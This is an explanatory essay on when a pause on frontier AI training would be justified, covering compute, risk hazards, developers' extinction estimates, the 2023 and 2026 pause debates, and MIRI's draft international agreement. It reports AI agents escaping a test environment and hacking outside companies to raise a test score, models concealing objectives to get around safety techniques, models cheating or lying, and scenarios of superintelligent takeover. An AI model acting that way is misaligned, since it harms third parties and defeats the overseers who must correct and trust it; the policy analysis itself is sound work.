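# When a pause on frontier AI training would be the right policy: extinction risk and the options between a halt and no regulation

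## What a pause would stop, and how the debate reached its present form

A pause on frontier AI training would stop developers from building AI models more capable than the best that exist. Supporters fear that such models could escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Some want a halt, meaning an indefinite pause until developers can show that further training is safe. Others would stop training only after a warning sign, and still others would slow it down or monitor it closely without slowing it. A common view is that stopping makes sense only if the chance of human extinction is high, and that developers who say it is high should stop. Judging that view requires knowing what a pause would stop, what it would allow, and how people measure the danger.

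### Frontier training and compute

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers compare the model's predictions with the real continuation of each text and adjust the numbers so that the model would have predicted better. They repeat this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the computers adjust the numbers to reinforce whatever led to a right answer. The amount of arithmetic in the first stage grows roughly with the size of the model times the amount of text, so doubling both requires about four times as much arithmetic.

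Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity behind frontier AI, and also the amount of calculation they supply. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its summary of key findings, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, would need about 16,000 years to do that many at its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so developers run enormous numbers of chips in parallel for months. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

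Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run, excluding other development costs, has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, puts the full cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

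A rule on frontier training would bind few companies, and those companies depend on equipment that is hard to hide. Five companies held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. One data centre that Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle draws about 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, draws on earlier work on compute governance to explain that compute is suited to regulation because outsiders can detect it and inspectors can monitor it and distinguish training from the everyday running of finished models.

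Compute is still only an input to a model's capability. In an explainer for the organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly used a fraction of the computing power. As training becomes more efficient, a compute threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year.

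### What would carry on

Gan divides a frontier developer's use of compute into three parts: serving customers (called inference), capability research (which includes training stronger models), and safety research. A pause would apply to capability research. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now, businesses could keep finding uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which accompanied the best-known call for a pause, likewise exempted systems already on the market and most AI research. Narrow AI, meaning systems built for one job such as reading medical scans or predicting protein shapes, would normally be unaffected too, because it does not need frontier-scale training runs.

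The exact limits of a pause are harder to define. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a simple version in which companies must spend all their compute on outside customers. This would also stop work on internal models that the public never sees. But during the pause a company could still stockpile data for its next training run and make its existing models cheaper to operate. The rule would also block safety research that needs large amounts of compute. If the government made an exception for such research, inspectors would have to distinguish it from capability research, and the project considers most research a mixture of the two.

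A pause stops the same training whether the spare chips go to customers or to safety researchers, but that choice could leave the world in a quite different position when training resumes.

### How to measure the danger

The catastrophe at issue is advanced AI killing everyone or permanently taking control from humanity. A risk figure such as "10 percent" is incomplete without a time period, so Gan uses a hazard, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

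Take a hazard of 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99¹², or about 0.89. The chance of catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent. It comes out slightly below 12 because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for the later months to add. (For a hazard that changes over time, Gan adds up the monthly values to a total H, and the probability is 1 − e^(−H). With H = 0.12 this again gives about 11 percent.)

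Danger can build up with time or with progress, and a pause affects the two differently. Gan illustrates this with a mountain expedition. Climbers face some danger for every day they spend high up, even if they stay still, because a storm may come, and a separate danger for every stretch they climb. In AI, state hazard builds up with each month a model of a given capability is in use, while step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Climbing more slowly to the same summit adds days of danger without reducing the total danger from the climb, unless the climbers use the extra time to improve their equipment.

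The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum post *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid strike as the typical state risk, since the chance of being hit grows with every year of waiting, and calls AI perhaps the clearest step risk. Gan says AI poses both kinds of risk, because a model in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time. This seems the better description now that models work for long stretches without supervision. It also means that some risk would remain during a pause.

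The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant. AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors, so progress can speed up further progress. The AI Futures Project defines a takeoff period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. In its worked example, this period lasts eighteen months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Spread evenly, that would be a hazard of nearly 8 percent a month. The project offers these numbers as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about them. It expects the later months to be more dangerous than the early ones, so the timing of a pause matters as well as its length.

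### The range of policies

| Policy | What it does | Frontier training meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops frontier training with no fixed end, until developers show that more of it is safe | Stops at once |
| Conditional pause | Stops frontier training when a stated sign of danger appears, such as a failed safety test | Continues until the sign appears |
| Readiness to pause | Creates the legal powers, monitoring and agreements for a quick stop, with no decision to use them | Continues |
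| Pacing | Limits how fast capabilities grow | Continues, more slowly |
| Close monitoring | Gives outside assessors a view inside the companies | Continues under observation |
| No new rules | Relies on existing law and the companies' own policies | Continues |

A government could adopt several of these together, and most of the stricter ones would need some monitoring to work. The proposal that made the subject famous does not fit any row well, because it set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when training could resume.

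### The 2023 letter and the forum debate

That proposal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures. In its FAQs, it conceded that the wider reforms in the letter would take longer than six months, and said it hoped the letter would channel political will towards them.

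Many who signed the letter did not expect a pause, and some did not want the one it proposed. For *Why They're Worried*, a study for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them among the first signatories. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the contributors. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. These signatories wanted to slow the race, give cautious companies some cover against their competitors, and get regulators and the public to pay attention.

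A large majority of the respondents also did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power, among other things. The sample is small and self-selected, so the findings can't be generalized to the other thirty thousand signatories. Still, they suggest that people can support a pause without thinking extinction is likely, since most of these experts signed for other reasons.

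AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter, arguing that it focused on hypothetical threats and neglected the present misuse of AI. The heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, did not sign. According to the Indian Express, Amodei later said that people would have learned little about controlling dangerous models from a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak. He compared studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

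Later in 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity whose community takes extinction risks seriously, hosted a written debate on pausing AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. The participants all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about a pause, and the organisers could find nobody to defend the six-month version. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big run, so the pause might stop nothing. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, and the companies would then use all the improvement in one jump (a "compute overhang"), whereas gradual progress would have let them find faults in simpler models first. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the rest.

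Alexander sorted the positions people defended into four camps. One wanted to save the pause until just before dangerous AI arrives, and to make it as long as the leading developers' lead over their rivals allows. Another wanted to pause until a regulator could examine new frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs. A third wanted a total stop, perhaps for decades. Nora Belrose and others wanted no pause, partly because they thought the work of making AI behave as intended was going well. David Manheim, who argued for the regulatory version, came to believe that most of the differences were about predictions and few were about values. This is one participant's impression, and Alexander remarked that most people stated their position without staying to debate it. If Manheim is right, though, evidence about how AI behaves could move people from one camp to another.

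### The revival of 2026

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a new request that was much closer to a halt. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatures.

In 2026 the developers themselves took up the question. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes how much of its own development work it now hands to AI systems and how that could lead to a system that designs its own successor. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*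 (2026) treats this as a call for a pause, which goes further than the quoted words. It also reports Anthropic's condition that leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and be able to verify it. According to the same analysis, the reception was cool. The White House gave no support, and sceptics noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before the publication. On 9 June the company released two new models.

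The debate became more urgent in July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

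OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, The Indian Express reports, and its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind promptly endorsed. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but Altman and Amodei had not. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. By then the debate had partly moved away from pauses of a fixed number of months. The AI Futures Project had proposed limits on companies' use of compute and on the risk they may run each month, and in November Gan asked whether a government could cap both the monthly risk and the total delay.

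## The argument that developers who believe the risk is high should stop

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies agreed that progress at the frontier should slow down. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, noted that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Dario Amodei published the essay that started this agreement. To many people this looks like a contradiction, because anyone who thinks a technology may well kill everyone should surely stop building it. Written out, the complaint has four premises:

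1. The leading developers believe that the catastrophe probability is high, say 10 percent or more.
2. Nobody may impose a risk of that size on other people without their consent.
3. A pause would lower the risk.
4. A pause is achievable.

The argument's conclusion is that these developers should stop, or at least support a stop. A company can stop by itself, whereas supporting a stop means asking governments to impose one on everybody, which a company can do while it continues training.

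### Believing in a high risk and being willing to run it

People who make this argument often say that developers "accept" a high risk, which can mean that they believe the risk is high or that they are willing to run it. Elon Musk came close to expressing that willingness in July 2025, when he said AI would most likely turn out well, but that even if it didn't he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, believes the risk is high and refuses to run it. Many who stay at the companies think the risk is high and would prefer that nobody ran it, but expect others to run it whatever they do. The argument applies directly to Musk's attitude, but it works against people who expect others to continue only if their own stopping would change something.

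A second confusion is between the claim that a pause is right *if* the risk is high and the claim that it is right *only if* the risk is high. The four premises support the first claim but have no bearing on the second.

Both claims fail as general rules, because what a pause achieves is a reduction in risk. Suppose one pause would cut the catastrophe probability from 30 percent to 29, and another would cut it from 3 percent to 1. The second averts twice as much risk although it starts from a tenth of the danger. A high risk raises the ceiling on what a pause could gain, but the gain might still be tiny. And a risk that few would call high can be worth a good deal of trouble to reduce, since 1 percent of everyone alive is about 80 million people. (How much delay a given reduction would justify is a separate calculation.)

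Some people also want to slow AI for reasons other than extinction. The columnist Gwynne Dyer, writing in the Cyprus Mail, thinks the chance of extinction is "probably vanishingly small" and still supports the slowdown because AI could cause many smaller catastrophes. He was defending pacing rather than a pause, but some experts who did not expect extinction also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

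### What developers and researchers have said

The first premise depends on figures that people gave in interviews, posts and questionnaires, and these figures measure different things.

| Who | When | Figure | Outcome | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | Before September 2026 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | 30 years |
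| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction | 3 years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
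| AI researchers, median answer | December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | None stated |

Amodei gave his figure on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term and instead gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of "really, really well". That leaves no room for an outcome in between, so he was probably speaking loosely. He had earlier given a range of 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt. An engineered pandemic or a lasting dictatorship could fit either description and leave most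 people alive. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, presents the range as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei doesn't seem to have given an estimate for extinction alone, which could be much lower.

Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, does mean extinction. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives his older estimate as 10 to 20 percent over thirty years. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The new figure is more alarming because it covers a much shorter period. Spread evenly, it is a risk of about 0.09 percent a month, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 percent for the older estimate. But Hinton has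 also said that people who give such probabilities are "just making a wild guess", a remark that Axios quotes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The two highest figures come from a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which attributes the Williams estimate to a press report. Williams attached a condition to his estimate, but most of the others did not. This matters because a forecast may already include the response that the forecaster expects. In 2025 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but said he was optimistic because humanity will rally more to prevent the catastrophe as the risk rises (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)). If everyone shared his optimism and therefore did nothing, his forecast would fail. To judge a pause, one would want two estimates from each person, one with a pause and one without,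 but the table has no such pairs.

The largest recent body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey asked about the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the previous round. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent, raised by a minority of very high answers, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

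Most of these researchers are not the developers whom the argument addresses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about a tenth replied. It thinks staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers also date from December 2024, long before the incidents of summer 2026. Still, the survey makes it hard to dismiss the developers' figures as salesmanship, since about half of a much wider group gives figures just as high. A newer survey is more directly relevant to policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though that result combines people who want a stop with people who want only a slower pace.

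Anthropic's securities filing, which became public on 26 October 2026, contains the most formal statement of the risk by any developer, but it includes no probability. The company wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponized them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It added that this concern exists even "within our organization". American law requires a company selling shares to list whatever might hurt investors, so such a warning doesn't mean that the company thinks the event is likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as playing down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and presenting most alignment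 problems as ordinary business troubles. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but not that it considers the risk high, as the first premise requires.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

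That claim is about what his colleagues believe, and it contains no number. Hubinger, speaking for himself, soon replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own figure of more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably act as people intend) and is "not clearly on track" to get one, as IBTimes reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both he and Coxon said that present models do not threaten extinction. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

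Some people saw the episode, which came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, as marketing. Coxon's finances are evidence against that. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would have to.

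The post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had already turned against data centres. He also cites research on how repetition alone can make a belief seem more plausible. This can happen as easily with true warnings as with false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning. The confirmations from current staff are better evidence, at least of what people inside Anthropic think.

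### Who could consent

Much of the second premise's appeal comes from comparisons with ordinary products. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Airline passengers could refuse to board, whereas people can't opt out of an extinction risk from AI. Axios also notes that inside an AI company "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But that uncertainty is a poor defence, because a regulator would hardly approve an aircraft on the grounds that its engineers didn't know how to estimate the danger.

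Taken literally, though, the consent premise forbids too much. Nobody can ask eight billion people, and the premise would also rule out power stations and aviation, which put bystanders at some risk without asking each of them. A workable version would have a public authority decide on the bystanders' behalf. A columnist in Common Dreams takes this line, writing that Anthropic has warned its investors, while the public bears the catastrophic risk "without ever having been asked". Because insurance and damages can't make up for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate, the columnist wants Congress to require a licence, independent testing, and a legal power to halt training or release. The columnist is in favour of AI and asks mainly for Anthropic's share sale to wait until such a law exists. This version of the premise leads to a licensing system, and to a pause only if the authority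 refuses permission.

Patients would also die during a pause they had not agreed to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and argues that not building AI deprives humanity of similar cures. Defenders of the premise can answer that creating a new danger is worse than being slow to remove an old one. Most people draw that distinction, though it matters less as the cures become more certain and the danger shrinks.

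### Whether the risk is a lottery

Amodei objects to how this argument pictures the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that people wrongly imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well the company can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, people can make the risks very small.

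Amodei is right that a risk estimate for AI isn't like the odds at roulette, but this supports his position less than it seems to. His 25 percent was presumably a forecast of what people would choose, since he says he has held this view from early in his career. No single company makes all the choices, and one of the most important is speed. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk". That is very close to the third premise, so he and the people who want a stop disagree about whether slowing down would provide enough time.

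The choices that companies have made so far are also less reassuring than the ones he describes. Wang and Soni report Anthropic's own figure that safety work received only about 6 percent of the company's research computing power during one week it sampled in July. Hubinger's statement that no plan exists for superintelligence also makes it hard to be very confident that companies can make the right choices. Both men could be correct if safe AI is possible but nobody knows yet how to build it. In that case, the possibility offers little reassurance about the next two models.

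### Whether one company's stopping would help

The most common reply from inside the companies is that stopping alone would achieve little. According to Coxon, staff at Anthropic expect nobody else to behave responsibly and conclude that they "must do it themselves, despite the risk". Suppose five companies are at the frontier, the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, and one company stops. If the other four reach the same capabilities a few months later, the risk may still be close to 20 percent. It could even rise if the company that stopped was the most careful.

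The strength of this excuse depends on why imposing a risk is wrong. If it is wrong because of the danger a company adds, a company that adds none has done nothing wrong. But if taking part is itself wrong, the excuse fails, just as it would for someone who joined a mob that was going to attack anyway. People who judge actions by their consequences will tend to favor the first view. Better forecasts would not settle the dispute, because it is a moral one.

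The excuse that other companies would carry on applies only to a company that stops alone. Supporters of a halt mostly agree that one company stopping isn't enough, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The Common Dreams column describes the race as a standard collective-action problem, the kind people solve with laws, monitoring and enforcement. A developer who says "we would stop if the others did" should therefore want somebody to make the others stop.

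In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. The first is an objection to a pause that China stays out of, and would lose most of its force if China joined. Whether China would join is a hard question about rivals and verification. Coxon thinks fear of rivals can go too far, and said it sometimes feels like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The other two reasons would apply even to a pause that everybody kept, but they depend on how large the remaining risk is, which is the subject of the argument's first premise. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent can comfortably give Amodei's answer, but someone who thinks it is 25 percent would need great confidence that slowing down will reduce the risk nearly as much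 as stopping.

### Whether something cheaper would do

Even if all four premises are true, a pause might not be the best policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doing nothing leaves a 20 percent risk, a pause cuts it to 8 percent, and a strict regulator with the power to block dangerous models cuts it to 9 percent while useful work continues. The third premise compares a pause only with doing nothing, but a developer who rejects a pause may be comparing it with the regulator.

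Supporters of a pause can reply that such alternatives have not worked as well in practice as intended. According to The Business Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them under competitive pressure. This is strong evidence against voluntary promises, but it is less informative about a regulator with legal powers, which the United States has not yet tried. A pause would need much the same legal powers, so doubts about whether governments would ever create them count against both policies.

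### The dispute over candour

If many people privately think AI development should stop but don't say so, a pause will look less achievable than it is. Connor Leahy, a long-standing advocate of a stop, and a co-author who signs as Gabe argued on the EA Forum that this was happening, when Anthropic's first safety policy was still new. They reported that too many of the people they had talked to, including safety researchers and investors, reasoned the same way. These people thought a stop would be ideal but wasn't feasible, and that asking for it would make them look extreme and reduce their influence over what was feasible. They would therefore support milder rules and not say that they favored a stop. Leahy and Gabe called this lying and said it did practical damage, because it made the milder rules seem moderate and anyone who asked for a stop seem fringe.

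Commenters raised two good objections. One compared the milder advocacy to campaigning for a minimum wage of $15 an hour while preferring $20, which is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't deny the preference. Another asked whether most of these people believed in a stop at all. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were treating plain disagreement as dishonesty. A third commenter largely defended the suspicion of dishonesty. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman about his statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman talked about jobs, and when pressed said he feared "significant harm to the world". This commenter thought that anyone who put the risk as high as 10 percent had a duty to tell an elected government so plainly.

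Coxon repeated part of the charge in 2026. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. The public replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton support his claim about the fear, but they don't show that these people want a stop. A person can be very afraid of a technology and still think that slowing it down, or staying in the race, is the best way to make it safer. The charge of hidden support for a pause remains unproven, and companies could do a lot to settle it by letting an outside body poll their staff anonymously, with separate questions about the size of the risk and about a stop that applied to everyone.

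### What would make Anthropic stop

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He therefore accepts the argument's basic logic at some level of risk. But he names no test result that would change the company's view, and nobody outside the company who would judge the matter.

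If the promise is taken literally, almost no evidence could trigger it. A dangerous model would show only that one attempt had failed, and the company could always hope that the next would succeed. The July incident at OpenAI did not lead to a stop. Amodei said it could have been catastrophic with more capable agents and a similar degree of misalignment, and he concluded that the industry should slow down. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence did not lead to a stop either.

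More persuasive evidence might be a series of models in which the same dangerous behaviour returned after every attempt to remove it, and grew worse as capabilities rose. But researchers would have to be able to detect this pattern. Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The evidence that should stop the company could therefore become harder to find as the danger grows.

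Anthropic's record also gives some reason for doubt. In September 2023 it promised in writing to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under third-level precautions without the detailed warning-sign tests that the promise had covered. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old rule and that its current policy defined thresholds for the fourth level. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule it wrote before it understood the problem, but a remark in parentheses binds it even less than that rule did. Stopping has also become much more expensive since then. The Common Dreams column cites reports of at least $518 billion in computing commitments, about 80 percent of which Anthropic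 cannot cancel.

The promise also puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried. Anthropic will continue unless something convinces it that safe AI is impossible, so training goes on while the evidence is unclear. Supporters of a halt want developers to stop until they can show that further training is safe.

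## The case for a halt until safety is shown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the most detailed case for a halt. It began in 2000 with technical research on AI safety and turned to policy in 2023.

MIRI's argument starts from how little anyone knows about a model's goals. Developers don't write those goals in. Training sets the numbers that make up the model, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the model is aiming at or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI points out that developers still fail at much easier tasks. Users can talk models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat or lie despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

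MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only when models are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. A superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental work, might kill everyone to stop them from creating rivals, or because its plans were incompatible with human survival. The danger would be the same whichever company or country built it, so MIRI wants a worldwide halt.

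### What the different groups ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has the broadest support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon among the signatories too. The statement concerns superintelligence and sets no limit on compute, so a person could sign it and still want companies to train models somewhat stronger than today's. MIRI argues that states should also halt frontier training, because nobody knows which further step towards superintelligence would produce it.

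PauseAI (2024), a protest movement, asks for a UN treaty and an international agency that would approve large training runs. Developers could not train a general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4 unless they could guarantee its safety. This ban would cover training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took, and any model that its developer expects to surpass GPT-4. If alignment turns out to be impossible, PauseAI wants the ban to be permanent.

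In *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then a stable system of international oversight, and finally a science of measuring intelligence and building AI that is safe by design. Its founder, Miotti (2026), argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In Canada, ControlAI has won support for a "trust but verify" ban from several senators and from Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs, among others.

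### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025, with fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rule would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to disclose their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

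People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train those models further with more than 10²³ operations. The coalition could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it proposes limiting compute instead. It set the ceiling slightly below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025, to leave a margin for better training methods.

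The next articles deal with chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared site under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on an unregistered cluster would be impractically slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the same ceiling in under three hours, so a yearly inspection would be useless there. Inspectors would watch large sites continuously and track new chips from the factory onwards. Where they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. (How well inspectors could tell is a question about verification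 technology.)

MIRI also wants to restrict research, although it calls this "controversial and normally a bad idea". The compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After six more years at that rate, one operation would achieve as much as 729 (3⁶) do today, and a developer could train a model better than Grok 4 while staying under the ceiling. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brought roughly two years of improvement at once.

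The restrictions would therefore cover better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of training across many small clusters, and more efficient chips. States would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching any research that the coalition prohibited outright. MIRI thinks this is enforceable because the top companies employ only around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Deciding what to forbid would be harder. If most AI research mixes safety with capability, as the AI Futures Project believes, a ban on better training methods would also stop some of the safety work that a halt is meant to allow time for. MIRI leaves that decision to a technical body that the coalition would set up.

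The United States and China would together form the council in charge, and each could veto any decision. Surprise inspections need the council's consent, so either country could block one at its own sites. To make up for this, MIRI relies partly on the two countries' intelligence services and on asylum for whistleblowers. If any state tried to build superintelligence anyway, even one that never signed, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would agree not to retaliate against such an attack.

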